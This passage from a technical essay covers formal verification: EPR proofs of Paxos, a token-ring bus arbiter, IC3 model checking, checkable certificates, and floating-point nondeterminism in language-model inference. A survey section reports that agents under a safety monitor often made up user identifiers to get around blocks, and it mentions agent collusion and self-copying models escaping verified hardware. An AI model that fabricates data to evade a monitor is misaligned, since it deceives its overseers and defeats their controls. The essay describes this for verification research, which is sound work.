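where I′ is the same condition applied to the state after the step. For a protocol with any number of nodes, these three statements have to be true in structures of every size. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can confirm all such statements, so even a correct invariant may defeat an automatic checker. This happens in practice. According to Padon, Losa and colleagues (2017), in *Paxos Made EPR*, undecidable reasoning was a major hurdle for IronFleet, an earlier project that verified distributed software.

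Their remedy is to keep the statements inside a decidable part of first-order logic called *effectively propositional logic* (EPR). In an EPR formula, every "there exists" comes before every "for all", and there are no functions. To check an invariant I, a solver looks for a violation, such as a state that satisfies I and a step after which I is false. Suppose the formula for a violation has the form "there exist x and y such that for all z, ...", and a structure with a million elements satisfies it. If we remove every element except x and y, the "for all" part is still true, because it now covers fewer elements. So if there is a violation at any size, there is one with at most two elements. In general, the solver only needs to check structures with at most as many elements as the formula has "there exists" variables and constants.

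This works like a cutoff, but for a single step of the protocol rather than a whole run. The sentence $\varphi_M$ that describes a Turing machine's run is not in EPR, because defining "the next moment" puts a "there exists" inside a "for all".

Safety is still undecidable in general because, as Padon and colleagues note, their modelling language can express any computation even when the starting states and steps are in EPR. Someone has to propose a condition, and the algorithm decides only whether that condition is an inductive invariant.

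EPR is one of several known restrictions that make truth in all finite structures decidable. The table gives the worst-case complexity of finding a counterexample.

| Restriction | What one gives up | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| EPR | Counterexample formulas with "for every x there is a y" | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Two-variable logic | Statements that need three elements at once, such as "if x is before y and y is before z, then x is before z" | NEXPTIME-complete |
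| Guarded fragment | Statements about elements that no relation links | Complete for doubly exponential time |
| Finite words | All structures except a single line of labelled positions | Grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials |
| Bounded treewidth | All structures that are not close to a tree, including large grids | Grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials |

These computational requirements are also worst cases. Esparza and colleagues use a logic of finite words, which has highly optimised solvers. A ring of n dining philosophers fits this logic well because one can write its state as a row of n letters.

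### Paxos for any number of nodes

Paxos is a family of protocols, originally by Leslie Lamport, that let a group of computers agree on one value even if some of them stop working and the network loses messages. The safety requirement is that no two computers ever decide on different values. Google used Paxos in Chubby, a service that coordinates access to shared resources.

The protocol proceeds in numbered rounds, each with an owner:

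1. The owner asks the nodes to join the round. A node that joins promises to take no further part in lower rounds, and reports its most recent vote.
2. Once a majority has joined, the owner proposes a value. This must be the value from the highest-numbered round among the reported votes. If there are no votes, the owner may choose any value.
3. Each node votes for the proposal unless it has already joined a higher round. When a majority has voted for a value in the same round, that value is decided.

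Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 out of five vote for A in round 1, which decides A. The owner of round 2 then hears from nodes 3, 4 and 5. Node 3 reports its vote, so the owner has to propose A. Because any two majorities share a node, no later owner can miss a decision.

The central part of the invariant is that if $v_2$ has been proposed in round $r_2$, then for every earlier round $r_1$ and every other value $v_1$, each majority contains a node that has left $r_1$ without voting for $v_1$. That node will never vote for $v_1$ in $r_1$, so $v_1$ can never get a majority there.

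To state all this in first-order logic, Padon and colleagues replaced the round numbers with elements of an ordered set, and majorities with abstract "quorums". The proof's only assumption about quorums is that any two share a node. The resulting model contains no arithmetic and does not depend on the number of nodes.

The statement "any two quorums have a node in common" still has a "there exists" after a "for all". An extension of EPR permits this if the elements have types and the dependencies between types never form a cycle. Every pair of quorums requires a node, but if nodes never require further quorums, the process stops and small models are still enough. The first version of the invariant contained a cycle because it defined "node n has left round r" as "n has joined some round higher than r". A statement about every round therefore required another round to exist.

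The solution was to add two relations to the model. The first directly records which nodes have left which rounds, and the model updates it whenever a node joins a round. The second records which nodes have joined a round, without the details of their messages.

With these changes, the check became decidable, but it failed. Ivy, the verification tool, returned a counterexample with one node, two rounds and two values. The node had voted for $v_1$ in the first round. According to the new bookkeeping, it had joined the second round, but no message reported its vote, so the owner could propose $v_2$. As with the vanished fork, the real protocol never reaches this state. The researchers changed the model so that the choice of proposal depends on the votes instead of the reports. Ivy confirmed that this makes no difference in any state the protocol can reach. After they added two conditions linking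 the new relations to each other and to the messages, the proof succeeded.

The final invariant has eleven conditions, and the solver Z3 checked it in about one second on a laptop. Z3 never finished on the original version, and even with two values and 16 rounds, nine out of ten runs exceeded the five-minute limit. The same two relations, with small changes, also worked for five variants of Paxos, the slowest of which took 4.7 seconds on average. For one of these, Stoppable Paxos, the published rule for proposing commands did not fit into EPR. The researchers found a looser rule that did, and proved that the protocol is still safe under it.

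The seconds are machine time. People still had to write the model (under 60 lines for basic Paxos), the invariant, the extra relations and the rewrites, which Padon and colleagues acknowledge takes expertise and creativity. They compare this work with Verdi, a project that used a proof assistant to verify an implementation of a similar protocol, and write that such systems take experts many months and thousands of lines of proof. The comparison somewhat favors EPR, because Verdi covers running code and the EPR proofs cover only the design. The EPR proofs also don't show that Paxos ever reaches a decision, and it may not if nodes keep starting new rounds.

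Cutoffs offer another way to prove Paxos safe. In 2017 Ognjen Marić and colleagues showed that algorithms written in a certain language for consensus protocols have a cutoff, which for Paxos is 5 nodes. However, that language cannot express Multi-Paxos, the version that agrees on a sequence of commands.

### A bus for any number of masters

AMBA AHB is a bus standard from the chip designer Arm for connecting processors, memory and other devices on a chip. Devices called masters request the bus, and an arbiter grants it to one of them at a time. In *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study*, Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov (2014) used a program to construct an arbiter from the specification rather than verifying an existing one, so the result is correct by construction. Earlier tools had to build a new arbiter for each number of masters, and their running time and the arbiter's size both rose steeply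 with that number.

Their arbiter is a token ring with one process per master. Token rings have small cutoffs, so the program only had to find a process that is correct in a small ring. But the specification was not written for a ring, and the researchers had to change it by hand:

- Some signals belong to the bus as a whole, whereas a process knows only its own state. Each process therefore got its own copy of these signals, and simple extra logic outputs the copy of whichever process has the token.
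- A process may grant the bus only while it has the token. This guarantees that two masters never have the bus at once, and it leaves only requirements about single processes.
- The standard specification gives the bus to master 0 immediately when there are no requests. A process without the token cannot do this, so the new version applies only at the moment the token arrives. It also needs an additional input that signals when nobody is requesting the bus.

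Even then, the program found no solution for an ordinary master's process within five hours. The researchers split the work into stages, again by hand, starting with one type of bus access and adding the others later. This produced a process with 14 states in about an hour. Master 0 needs its own process, and the first stage alone took three hours. For that stage, the researchers made the longest data transfers shorter than the standard requires, because the program found no solution for the original lengths within two hours. The claim to have solved AMBA for any number of masters is therefore slightly too strong.

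The arbiter reacts more slowly than a conventional one because a master has to wait for the token to arrive before it gets the bus. The designers accepted this delay to get a structure they could prove correct at every size.

### How model checkers avoid listing states

Deciding whether a single circuit can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete, but the best tools settle many large cases by reasoning about sets of states. They rely on *SAT solvers*, programs that decide whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be true. A simple method uses a solver to check whether any run of a fixed length, such as 50 steps, ends in a bad state. This is good at finding bugs, but it can't rule out bad states in longer runs.

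Aaron Bradley published IC3, also known as property-directed reachability (PDR), in 2011. It finds inductive invariants. For example, a 300-bit counter might start at zero and go up by two at each step, with the bad state being the one where every bit is 1. The counter passes through $2^{299}$ states before it returns to zero, so checking them all by running it is infeasible.

IC3 first uses the SAT solver to look for a state that leads to the bad one in a single step, and finds 11...101, which is two less than the bad state. To show that the counter never reaches 11...101, IC3 looks for a small part of that state that rules it out. The last bit suffices, because it is 0 at the start and adding two never changes it. The rule "the last bit is 0" is therefore an inductive invariant, and it excludes $2^{299}$ states at once, including the bad one.

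IC3 usually does not find the right rule immediately. "The first bit is 0" is also true for the first few steps, but not forever. IC3 keeps a series of conditions $F_1, F_2, \ldots$, where $F_k$ is true of every state the circuit can reach within k steps. It adds rules to these conditions as it excludes dangerous states, and copies each rule to later conditions as long as it still holds. When two successive conditions are the same, no step leads out of them, so they are an inductive invariant. If a dangerous state is reachable, IC3 returns the run that leads to it.

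Each query concerns a single step, so IC3 never has to encode a long run, but the number of queries can still be exponential. *Leveraging Datapath Propagation in IC3 for Hardware Model Checking* (2023) notes that IC3 slows down rapidly as the numbers in a design use more bits.

### The 2025 competition

Developers of these tools compare them in the Hardware Model Checking Competition. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) gives the results of the thirteenth edition, from October 2025. Each tool had one hour per problem on a machine with 16 cores and 120 gigabytes of memory.

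| Type of problem | Problems | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, circuits described bit by bit | 330 | 274 (83%) |
| Liveness, circuits described bit by bit | 264 | 220 (83%) |
| Safety, the same 330 designs described with whole numbers | 330 | 267 (81%) |
| Safety, designs that also contain arrays | 310 | 165 (53%) |

The tool rIC3, based on IC3, came first in two of the four categories. Of the 274 bit-level circuits it solved, 175 were safe and 99 were unsafe. Altogether, 86 of the 594 bit-level problems and 171 of the 640 others were not solved by any tool.

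The selected problems are harder than the collection they came from, so the percentages do not show how often model checking works in industry. The organisers started with 20,532 problems, removed 5,412 that every tool solved within ten seconds, and limited how many they took from each source.

In the bit-level safety category of the Hardware Model Checking Competition, an answer counts only if the tool also supplies a certificate that a separate program can check. For an unsafe circuit, the certificate is a run that ends in a bad state, and for a safe one it is essentially an inductive invariant, encoded as another circuit. Checking the invariant takes five SAT queries and one quick test. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined the certificates from the 2024 competition, whose problems included open-source processor cores, in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*.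 The tool rIC3 solved 248 of 319 problems, and checking all its certificates added 34% to the total time.

The certificates for safe circuits were short, averaging 1.74 times the size of the circuit. The largest had more than seven million gates, for a circuit with fewer than 2,000, and checking it still took less than 15 minutes. If every safe circuit had an invariant of polynomial size, one could guess it and check it with a few SAT queries, so PSPACE would collapse to a low level of the polynomial hierarchy, which most researchers believe is not the case. Circuits that people design to do a job seem to have short invariants far more often than the worst case suggests.

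Checking certificates also reveals errors in the tools. In 2024, 44 of 1,536 certificates were wrong, including eight supposed counterexamples for circuits that other tools had proved safe. In 2025, Preiner and colleagues found errors in 9 of the 992 bit-level certificates for properties that hold and in 23 of the 833 bit-level certificates for violations.

### Invariants and tools from AI

A valid certificate proves the same thing whether a person, a conventional program or an AI system produced it. An unreliable AI system can therefore search for proofs without making the result less reliable, as long as the checker is correct.

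*Neural Model Checking* uses a neural network as the certificate. For a property such as "every request eventually gets an answer", a certificate can be a function that assigns each state a number, which falls at every step while the request is waiting. If the number can fall only finitely often, the wait has to end. The method trains a network on random runs of the circuit, then uses a SAT solver to check whether the network meets the conditions in every state, including those not seen in training. On a set of standard hardware designs, it outperformed leading academic and commercial model checkers.

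In *IC3-Evolve* (2026), a language model rewrites parts of an IC3 model checker. IC3 must repeatedly make choices, such as which bits to drop when it turns a dangerous state into a general rule. A bad choice slows the tool but should not make its answer wrong. The language model proposes new code for making these choices, and the system screens each proposal by checking the proofs and counterexamples that the modified tool produces. A modified tool that passes on the test circuits could still have a bug that shows up on other circuits. But if the tool must also supply a certificate for each new circuit, checking that certificate would catch a wrong answer.

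Interest in combining AI with formal methods is growing. Dutertre and Könighofer (2026), in *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design*, report that the conference widened its call for papers to include using AI to infer invariants and specifications, and verifying AI systems. It received 224 submissions, substantially more than in a typical year.

A checker does not catch a mistake in the requirement, as with the flawed Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture. The requirement for Paxos is one line long, and anyone who understands the protocol can see that it is correct. Nobody has a requirement for "the assistant does not deceive the user" that is as short and as easy to recognize as correct.

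### What a trained network lacks

Even with a precise requirement, a trained network would be a poor candidate for these methods. All nodes in Paxos follow the same rules, so one condition that begins "for every node" covers a thousand of them. A network's neurons have different weights, so a condition that is true of one may not be true of another.

The Paxos proof also depends on leaving out the arithmetic. It needs only the order of the rounds and the fact that quorums overlap, and EPR can express both. A neural network's output depends on the exact values of its weights, and there is no known way to replace the weights with a few such facts while keeping the behaviour that matters.

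A safe network on a finite machine has an inductive invariant, since the set of all states it can reach is one. But nothing in ordinary training favours networks whose invariants are short. In the dining philosophers protocol, philosopher 0 takes the forks in the opposite order to prevent deadlock, and the proof uses this rule to show that deadlock cannot occur. The bus designers gave up speed to get a structure with a known cutoff. When the Paxos invariant did not fit into EPR, the researchers could rewrite the protocol and use a tool to confirm that its behaviour was the same. To rewrite a trained network in this way, they would need to know which of its computations matter for the requirement.

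Engineers can still prove an invariant for the conventional software around a neural network by treating the network's output as an arbitrary signal from the environment, as in the proof of the $500 transfer limit.

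## Language models on actual machines

In a small enough environment, one can run the model in every situation it can reach and check the outcome. This accounts for what the network does, which an analysis ignores if it treats the network's output as an arbitrary signal. The result holds for the machine that ran the test and applies to other machines only if the model behaves the same way on them.

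### Checking one configuration

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb did this in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) with small language models that choose actions in simple games. In Frozen Lake, a player crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice to reach a frisbee in the opposite corner, and four of the squares are holes. The player moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side.

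The tool describes the starting state to the language model in a prompt, and a parser turns the model's reply into an action. The tool then adds every state this action can lead to, with its probability, and queries the model again for each new state. It stops when no new states appear, and it never builds states that the model's choices cannot reach. Storm, an existing model checker, then computes the exact probability of a bad event from the resulting finite graph.

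| Model | Taxi runs out of fuel | Player falls into a hole | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network trained on the game | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

These models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, so the probabilities are weak evidence about current ones. A probability of 0 also doesn't always mean that a model plays well. Mistral never fell into a hole, but it could never reach the frisbee either, because it could reach only four squares and the shortest route covers seven. A player who always tries to move up and slides along the top edge would produce the same graph.

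Running the language model takes nearly all the time. In Frozen Lake, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3n both produced graphs with 17 states. Gemma 3n took 3 seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours, or about 15 minutes per state. The largest graph in the study had 691 states and took 11 minutes.

The method treats the model as a black box, so it works for a network of any size, but it needs at least one query per state. Gross and colleagues also require the model to be *memoryless*, which means that each prompt describes only the current state. Most AI agents, however, keep a record of what they have done. If each action can have ten results, there are $10^{20}$ possible histories of 20 actions, and trying them all at one query per second would take about three trillion years.

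### How far agent verification reaches

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. The verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies demonstrates model checking on tasks like those in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, where a plan may contain hundreds of actions.

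Some checks scale better because they cover less. One tool in the review can analyse the graph of steps in an agent's workflow in less than a second for graphs with up to 5,000 nodes. But designers have to fix the graph in advance, and most deployed agents decide their next step as they go. Monitors that check each action just before it happens can work for such agents, but they cannot determine whether the task will end well. In one study, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents often made up user identifiers to get around a block.

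Someone also has to describe the environment and the requirement formally. On one benchmark, 96.1% of the planning problems GPT-4o produced were valid in form, but only 24.8% had the intended meaning. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating, usually because each rests on a single study in a narrow setting. Their original search also missed ten eligible studies, which they discovered when they repeated it in September 2026. Larger verified agents may therefore exist, but they found no method that combines soundness, completeness and scale.

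### Why the same weights give different answers

A language model with a fixed context window and fixed-width numbers is a finite machine, so its safety is decidable. But its weights and prompt do not fully determine its output, because the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

Most language models use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart, and the chip rounds each result to the nearest available number. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to about 1.0078. If it starts with 1, each small number is less than half the gap and is rounded away, leaving 1. In the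 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result here, but other sums still depend on the order.

A model adds thousands of products to compute a single value, and a chip divides this work among many cores. The division depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. Each core can compute whole sums when the batch is large, but when it is small, the software may split each sum between cores to keep them busy and then combine the parts. Spreading a model over several GPUs splits the sums again. Different types of chip also use different routines, and Nvidia's matrix-multiplication units round in undocumented ways that vary between generations.

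*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that the same batch on the same chip gives the same bits every time. But the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the same prompt can get different answers. In one test, Thinking Machines gave a model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

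A tiny rounding difference can change a token only when the two leading candidates are almost tied. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers produced with and without batching and found that hundreds of tokens often matched before the first difference, but very few after it.

### How large the differences are

Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Across the 12 combinations in BF16, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and its answer lengths had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The set has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of this model's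 answers differed between combinations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on one, two, four and eight GPUs with three batch sizes. Even with the random seed fixed, the 12 combinations gave 12 different outputs on each of the 30 problems.

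A model's output can also depend on the type of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared three generations of Nvidia GPU. In BF16, the text differed between at least two of them on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. Computing in FP32 reduced this to at most 0.51%.

More precision makes such differences rarer, but only identical arithmetic eliminates them. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the two most likely tokens at 2.6 million positions. At about 1% of them, the first token was at most about 10% more likely than the second. For small gaps, the share of positions with a gap below a given size was roughly proportional to that size, so cutting the rounding error to a tenth cuts the number of changed tokens to about a tenth.

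They also found a difference unrelated to arithmetic, caused by Llama 3.2's standard prompt template, which inserts the current date. When tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of problems appeared to give different outputs on different chips until the researchers held the date constant. A model checker that used this template would have verified the model only for prompts containing one day's date.

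### The cost of identical output

Engineers can make the output reproducible by fixing the order of the additions, but this prevents the software from choosing the fastest order for each batch. Gond and colleagues found that when one of the 11 requests on a server needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the server's output fell by 56%. The table compares several approaches, including the one from *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The measurements in the table come from different models and chips.

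| Approach | What can vary without changing the output | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same order for every batch size (Thinking Machines) | Batch size | A 26-second job takes 42 to 55 seconds |
| Fast generation, then a replay in a fixed order (Gond and colleagues) | Batch size | Grows with the share of requests that need it |
| Dummy requests that keep the batch size constant (Zhao and colleagues) | Other users' requests | A 19.4-millisecond step takes 32.6 milliseconds |
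| Same tree of additions within and between GPUs (Zhang and colleagues) | Batch size and number of GPUs | 22% to 63% more time |
| Fixed order in FP32 (Cooper and colleagues) | Batch size up to 64, and GPU generation | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier FP32 method |

The guarantee from Zhao and colleagues does not cover changes in hardware, software version, number format or number of GPUs. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order only in the layers that do most of the arithmetic. Those layers gave identical bits on all three GPUs, but one problem in one of the 12 tests still produced different text because another part of the model used a different routine on one of the GPUs.

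### A finite list of machines

In Gumbau Mezquita's Theorem 6, a system must be safe on every finite structure that represents hardware or an environment. The developer of a deployed model can instead check a finite list, such as the 12 combinations that Yuan and colleagues tested. Each check is decidable, so the barrier that comes from covering all sizes does not arise. At the speeds Gross and colleagues measured, 12 checks of Frozen Lake would take 36 seconds for Gemma 3n and about 51 hours for DeepSeek-R1. The operator would also have to prevent the model from running on machines that are not on the list, which matters most for a system that can copy itself.

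Batch size complicates the list because it can change while the model is writing an answer. With three possible batch sizes at each of 1,000 tokens, a server's load can vary in $3^{1000}$ ways, and one run at each size does not cover them all. The verifier has to treat the batch size as a signal from the environment, like the signals that made a small circuit hard to check. The verifier can ignore batch size if it never affects the output.

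A result from one machine transfers to another without further checks if the two produce identical bits. Otherwise, it takes a proof that the difference is too small to affect the property. *Spec2Weights* (2026) provides one for ReLU networks in FP32. Suppose layer ℓ has weights $W_\ell$ and constants $b_\ell$, and the layer before it would output $h_{\ell-1}$ in exact arithmetic. The rounding error after layer ℓ is then at most

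$$\epsilon_\ell=|W_\ell|\,\epsilon_{\ell-1}+\gamma_\ell\bigl(|W_\ell|(|h_{\ell-1}|+\epsilon_{\ell-1})+|b_\ell|\bigr),$$

where $\gamma_\ell$ is about $2^{-24}$ times the number of terms in each sum. The first part is the error passed on from earlier layers, and the second is the new rounding error. If the exact output is further from the decision threshold than the final error bound, the network makes the same decision for every order of addition. A single calculation then covers every machine that uses standard FP32 arithmetic.

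The proof does not cover the 16-bit arithmetic that language models normally use. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) shows how precision affects a small circuit built into a language model's weights. The circuit is certain to work if its error stays below 0.5. In FP32, the error is provably less than 0.15. In BF16, the bound is between 1.43 and 14.7, depending on how the chip adds, which is too high to guarantee that the circuit works. Actual errors in BF16 were much smaller, between 0.12 and 0.5, but about 1% of results still flipped on one model.

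Error bounds exist for entire networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) uses them to certify that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's answer. *TorchLean* (2026) proves such bounds in Lean, but its model of arithmetic is not yet fully connected to real chips. The bounds become very loose for deep models, and *TAO* (2025) computes them one operation at a time because carrying them through the whole network is "impractical for deep models".

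Even a tight error bound could not show that a language model always writes the same text, because its top two tokens are sometimes almost tied. But safety does not require identical text, and both versions of Feynman's birthplace are harmless. A verifier could follow both tokens whenever the gap between them is smaller than the error bound, and its result would then hold on every machine whose error stays within that bound. If 1% of positions are that close, a 1,000-token answer has about ten of them, which gives roughly $2^{10}$, or 1,024, versions to check. The loose bounds available for BF16 would give far more.

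### When the list stops being finite

A finite list is no longer enough if the guarantee has to cover any amount of memory, as it might for a model that can read and write files. The guarantee may also have to cover any number of agents. Dantas and colleagues note that checking each agent separately misses failures between agents, such as collusion or one agent's error setting off others. Verifying any number of agents together resembles verifying rings and broadcast protocols, where decidability depends on whether the agents have identities and what they can send one another.

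Verification can be decidable even when developers cannot list every future chip. The fixed-order method from Cooper and colleagues assumes only that each chip multiplies and adds in FP32 exactly as the international floating-point standard specifies. Any future chip that meets the standard will produce the same bits for the layers the method covers, so a result for those layers carries over without a new test. So far they have confirmed this only on Nvidia chips, and they describe identical results across manufacturers as an open problem.
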